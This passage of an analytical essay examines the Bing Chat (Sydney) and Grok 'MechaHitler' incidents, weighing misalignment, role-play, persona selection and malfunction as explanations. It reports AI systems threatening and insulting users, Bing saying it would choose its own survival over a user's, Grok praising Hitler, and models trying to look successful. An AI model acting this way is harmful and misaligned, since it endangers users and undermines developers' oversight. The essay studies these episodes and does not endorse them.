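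The praise of Hitler fits less well. Following an instruction well includes understanding its purpose. If a restaurant manager tells a waiter to match the mood of each table, the waiter follows that instruction badly by joining in when one table tells racist jokes, because a competent waiter would know the limits without being told. The lines also included instructions to stick to truth-seeking and neutrality, so Grok followed the instructions selectively.

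Grok's inconsistency that day is ambiguous evidence about its dispositions. 80,000 Hours says Grok praised Hitler when baited, then called him a genocidal monster in a follow-up. A model that closely followed each user's lead might do this, but so might one with no stable tendency to praise or condemn him.

Tests on other models could strengthen xAI's defence. If several models that are generally good at following instructions also praised Hitler when given the same prompt lines and threads, Grok's behaviour would look like an unfortunate side effect of a useful skill. But obedience is itself a disposition that comes from training, so the tests could show at most that Grok's disposition was normal, not that it played no part.

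### Whether Bing Chat was misaligned

AI safety researchers disagree about how much the word "misaligned" implies. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines misalignment as behaviour that diverges from what developers or users intended. This covers both mundane mistakes, such as advising somebody to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic, and lying in pursuit of a deeper goal.

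Hubinger called Bing misaligned on the day Microsoft first explained the chatbot's behavior. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (Hubinger, 2023), he collected screenshots of its threats and insults and concluded that Microsoft and OpenAI had done a surprisingly bad job of fine-tuning. Many of the failures seemed to him new, or worse than ChatGPT's. When readers questioned the word "misaligned", he explained that he meant relative to what the two companies presumably wanted.

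By that standard, both companies more or less admitted misalignment. Microsoft wrote of a style it "didn't intend", and xAI called Grok's replies "undesired". The conclusion would change only if a company had secretly wanted the behaviour. Parakhin liked a chatbot that was a little on edge, which is slight evidence that Microsoft wanted some of it, but his taste didn't extend to threats. xAI's deletions and apology suggest that it didn't want Grok's behaviour, although Mowshowitz quotes a joke by James Medlock that the episode looked like successful alignment, given what Musk posts.

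Hubinger's standard is easy to meet, though. Even Bing's mistake about the year would meet it. Some readers of his post asked whether the hostile text reflected anything like a hostile aim. One argued that a model can produce a sentence about harming someone without any plan to harm them.

Another reader proposed a test in which the user would tell Bing that seeing a certain actor's name would put the user's life in danger, then bring up the attacks that made Bing hostile. If Bing wanted to hurt the user, it could print the name. Somebody tried this in about five conversations. In most of them Bing became annoyed, and sometimes angry, and ended the conversation, but it never gave the name. This is only slight evidence against the idea that Bing's anger came with a wish to do harm, because the trials were few and informal, and Bing couldn't print the name once it had stopped answering.

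Even without such a wish, a model can be "misaligned" in a stronger sense than "imperfect". Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* uses the word for models that try to look successful, possibly at the expense of other objectives. The post does not attribute this to coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. Bing's hostility could be misaligned in a similar sense, as a harmful tendency that appeared in many conversations without any single goal behind it.

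Hubinger also suggested that such failures may be harder to remove from larger models, a hypothesis he called scary. GPT-4's later behavior is evidence against a strong version of it. In May 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT, by then running on GPT-4, about its use of the word "I". It replied that this was a linguistic convention and not a sign of self-awareness. Bing had run on an early version of the same model and had told von Hagen that it would probably choose its own survival over his. One calm answer to a much less provocative question is weak evidence, but it is consistent with how seldom ChatGPT has threatened people.

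### Whether users got the continuation they prompted

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a rival way to understand Bing. In its account, a chatbot plays a character that its instructions describe only briefly. The conversation then adds to that description or overrides it, so a user can lead the chatbot into playing a very different character, "deliberately or unwittingly".

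"Role play with large language models" gives the example of a game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object gives answers that are consistent with one another and names a suitable object at the end, without having picked one at the start. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. Similarly, there may have been no fact about what Bing "really" wanted before somebody asked it.

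Regenerating replies would also be a good way to test the claim that users got what they asked for. Suppose Microsoft had run von Hagen's question through the same model 100 times. If 95 replies were threatening, the screenshot would show the model's usual response to that context, but if only three were, it would show a rare one. The few replies that became public can't settle this, because people may not have posted the friendly ones.

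It also matters how ordinary the context was. If a chatbot turns hostile only after two hours of leading questions, the user is largely responsible. Roose's conversation comes close to this, at least until Bing refused to drop the subject of love. The argument over the year is different because it escalated when the user corrected a mistake. Users will often correct a search engine's mistakes, so a model that turns hostile in response has a serious fault, even if its behaviour can be described as role-play.

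Shanahan and colleagues would probably agree. They warn against taking much comfort from their account, since a chatbot that can send email or make payments could do real harm while playing a role. Their account mainly covers models without fine-tuning, and they cite experiments in which some forms of RLHF made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

Later research extends the idea to fine-tuned products. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to play many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The chance of a bad reply then has two parts. For each character *k* that the model might play:

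P(bad | c, w) = Σ_k P(k | c, w) × P(bad | k, c, w)

A model could be hostile in 0.5% of its replies for two different reasons. It might slip into the role of a villain in 1% of its replies and be hostile in half of those. Or it might always play the Assistant, but with an Assistant that is itself hostile 0.5% of the time. Users would see the same rate of hostility either way, but developers would fix the first problem by keeping the model in the Assistant role and the second by making the Assistant less hostile.

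Bing may have both played a poorly defined assistant character and switched to a different one. It threatened von Hagen while introducing itself as Bing and thanking him for using the product, which looks like a poorly defined assistant. With Roose, it announced that it was really Sydney, which looks more like a switch to another character. In Grok's case, the restored instructions called the assistant "maximally based" and so changed the assistant character.

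Marks and colleagues also give a clear example of a user getting the continuation they prompted. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's hidden reasoning, which presupposed a secret goal that the model had to take care not to reveal. The model completed the thought with "making paperclips", a stock example of what a rogue AI might want. The researchers found it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training had encouraged this goal. Roose's request for a secret similarly prompted Bing to supply one, but nothing comparable preceded Bing's lecture about good users.

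### Degree or kind

In July 2025, before xAI blamed the restored lines, the software engineer Sean Goedecke called Grok's Nazism "a failure of degree, not of kind" in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard*. He compared it with an incident that April, when OpenAI accidentally released a version of GPT-4o that endorsed whatever users believed, even that they could fly. In his account, OpenAI had wanted a model that made people feel good and Musk had wanted Grok to be more right-wing, but both models went further than intended.

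Goedecke argues that developers find personalities in a model rather than build them. Training moves the model towards one region of a large space of characters, and the model also acquires other traits found in that region. He cites the experiment in which training on insecure code made a model praise Nazis. According to Marks and colleagues, this happens because each training example is evidence about what sort of character would write it. The effect disappears if the user in the examples explicitly asks for insecure code, since complying with a request is not a sign of malice.

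The same reasoning applies to Grok's posts. An offensive post that a user explicitly requested is weak evidence about the character Grok was playing. Grok's remark about the surname Steinberg is stronger evidence, because the user had asked only who was in the picture.

"Degree" describes Grok's bluntness and obscenity well, since xAI's instructions had asked for some of both in moderation, but it fits the antisemitism poorly, because there is no reason to think xAI wanted any. Goedecke's own explanation suggests a difference in kind, since he expects unwanted traits to come with the wanted ones.

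xAI could test Goedecke's view by strengthening the restored instructions step by step, from "be direct" to the full text, and running the same threads each time. If the replies became gradually harsher, moving through ordinary conservative opinion to Nazism, he would be right. If they stayed civil until one step and then praised Hitler, the model would have switched to another character. The *New York Times* test, in which Grok moved to the right without expressing Nazi views, is weak evidence for a switch.

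Goedecke also bet that RLHF was involved, because the behaviour seemed too extreme for a prompt alone. This has not been confirmed or ruled out. Goedecke's guess that the prompt mentioned MechaHitler now looks wrong, because none of the eleven lines contains the name. 80,000 Hours traces it to a user's reference to the video game.

### Malfunction and misalignment together

xAI's head of legal affairs called the episode a bug, and Hubinger called Bing misaligned. These sound like competing diagnoses, but they are about different things. A malfunction is the failure of some part to do what its makers built it to do. Misalignment concerns whether the behaviour that results is what they wanted. A system can have either problem or both.

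Bing's faulty speaker labels could have caused a malfunction that better labels would have fixed completely, such as politely answering the wrong question. By contrast, when Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions, the search tool and the prompt worked as xAI had built them, as far as anyone knows, but the model still did something xAI considered undesirable.

The 8 July incident probably involved two problems. The software malfunctioned by adding instructions that xAI had retired, and the model processed them normally and produced replies that xAI did not want. Calling the first problem a bug doesn't settle whether the second shows a bad disposition.

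The diagnoses conflict only when someone offers one as the whole explanation. Settling the question for Bing would require knowing how often the original model was hostile after Microsoft repaired the labels but before any new training. If hostility almost disappeared, the malfunction would be enough to explain it. Settling it for Grok would require results from other models, which are missing.

### A warning or a bug

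People also disagree about how far either episode generalizes to other AI systems. 80,000 Hours calls Grok's breakdown a warning shot, because more powerful systems may be just as vulnerable to careless changes and hostile users. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* mentions both Sydney and MechaHitler and links such episodes to developers' poor understanding of where a model's character traits come from. Anthropic was promoting its own research on that subject, but Musk's struggle with Grok's prompt is consistent with that explanation.

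Gwern argued, with Sydney in mind, that people infer a "warning shot" rather than observe one. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people who already worry about AI see proof of danger where others see a minor bug that the company soon patched.

The argument explains why the episodes changed few minds, but it doesn't make the two readings equally good, because they lead to different predictions. If the problem was a bug, similar behaviour should stop once the company has repaired it, whereas if it was a sign of something deeper, the behaviour should return in contexts the repair didn't cover.

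Bing's later history fits the first prediction fairly well. Microsoft raised the limit to 30 turns without another scandal on the same scale, though by then it had also changed the model. Grok's history fits the second prediction better. According to 80,000 Hours, xAI tried in February 2025 to use the system prompt to stop Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as people who deserved the death penalty. With a little prodding, users still got it to suggest that Trump should die. The scandals of May and July followed. A week after the July breakdown, xAI adjusted the prompt again because Grok 4 had given its surname as MechaHitler.

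At about the same time, the US military announced contracts with four AI companies, including xAI. According to 80,000 Hours, the Department of Defense conceded that Grok's output was "questionable", but essentially argued that the same was true of every AI system it used.
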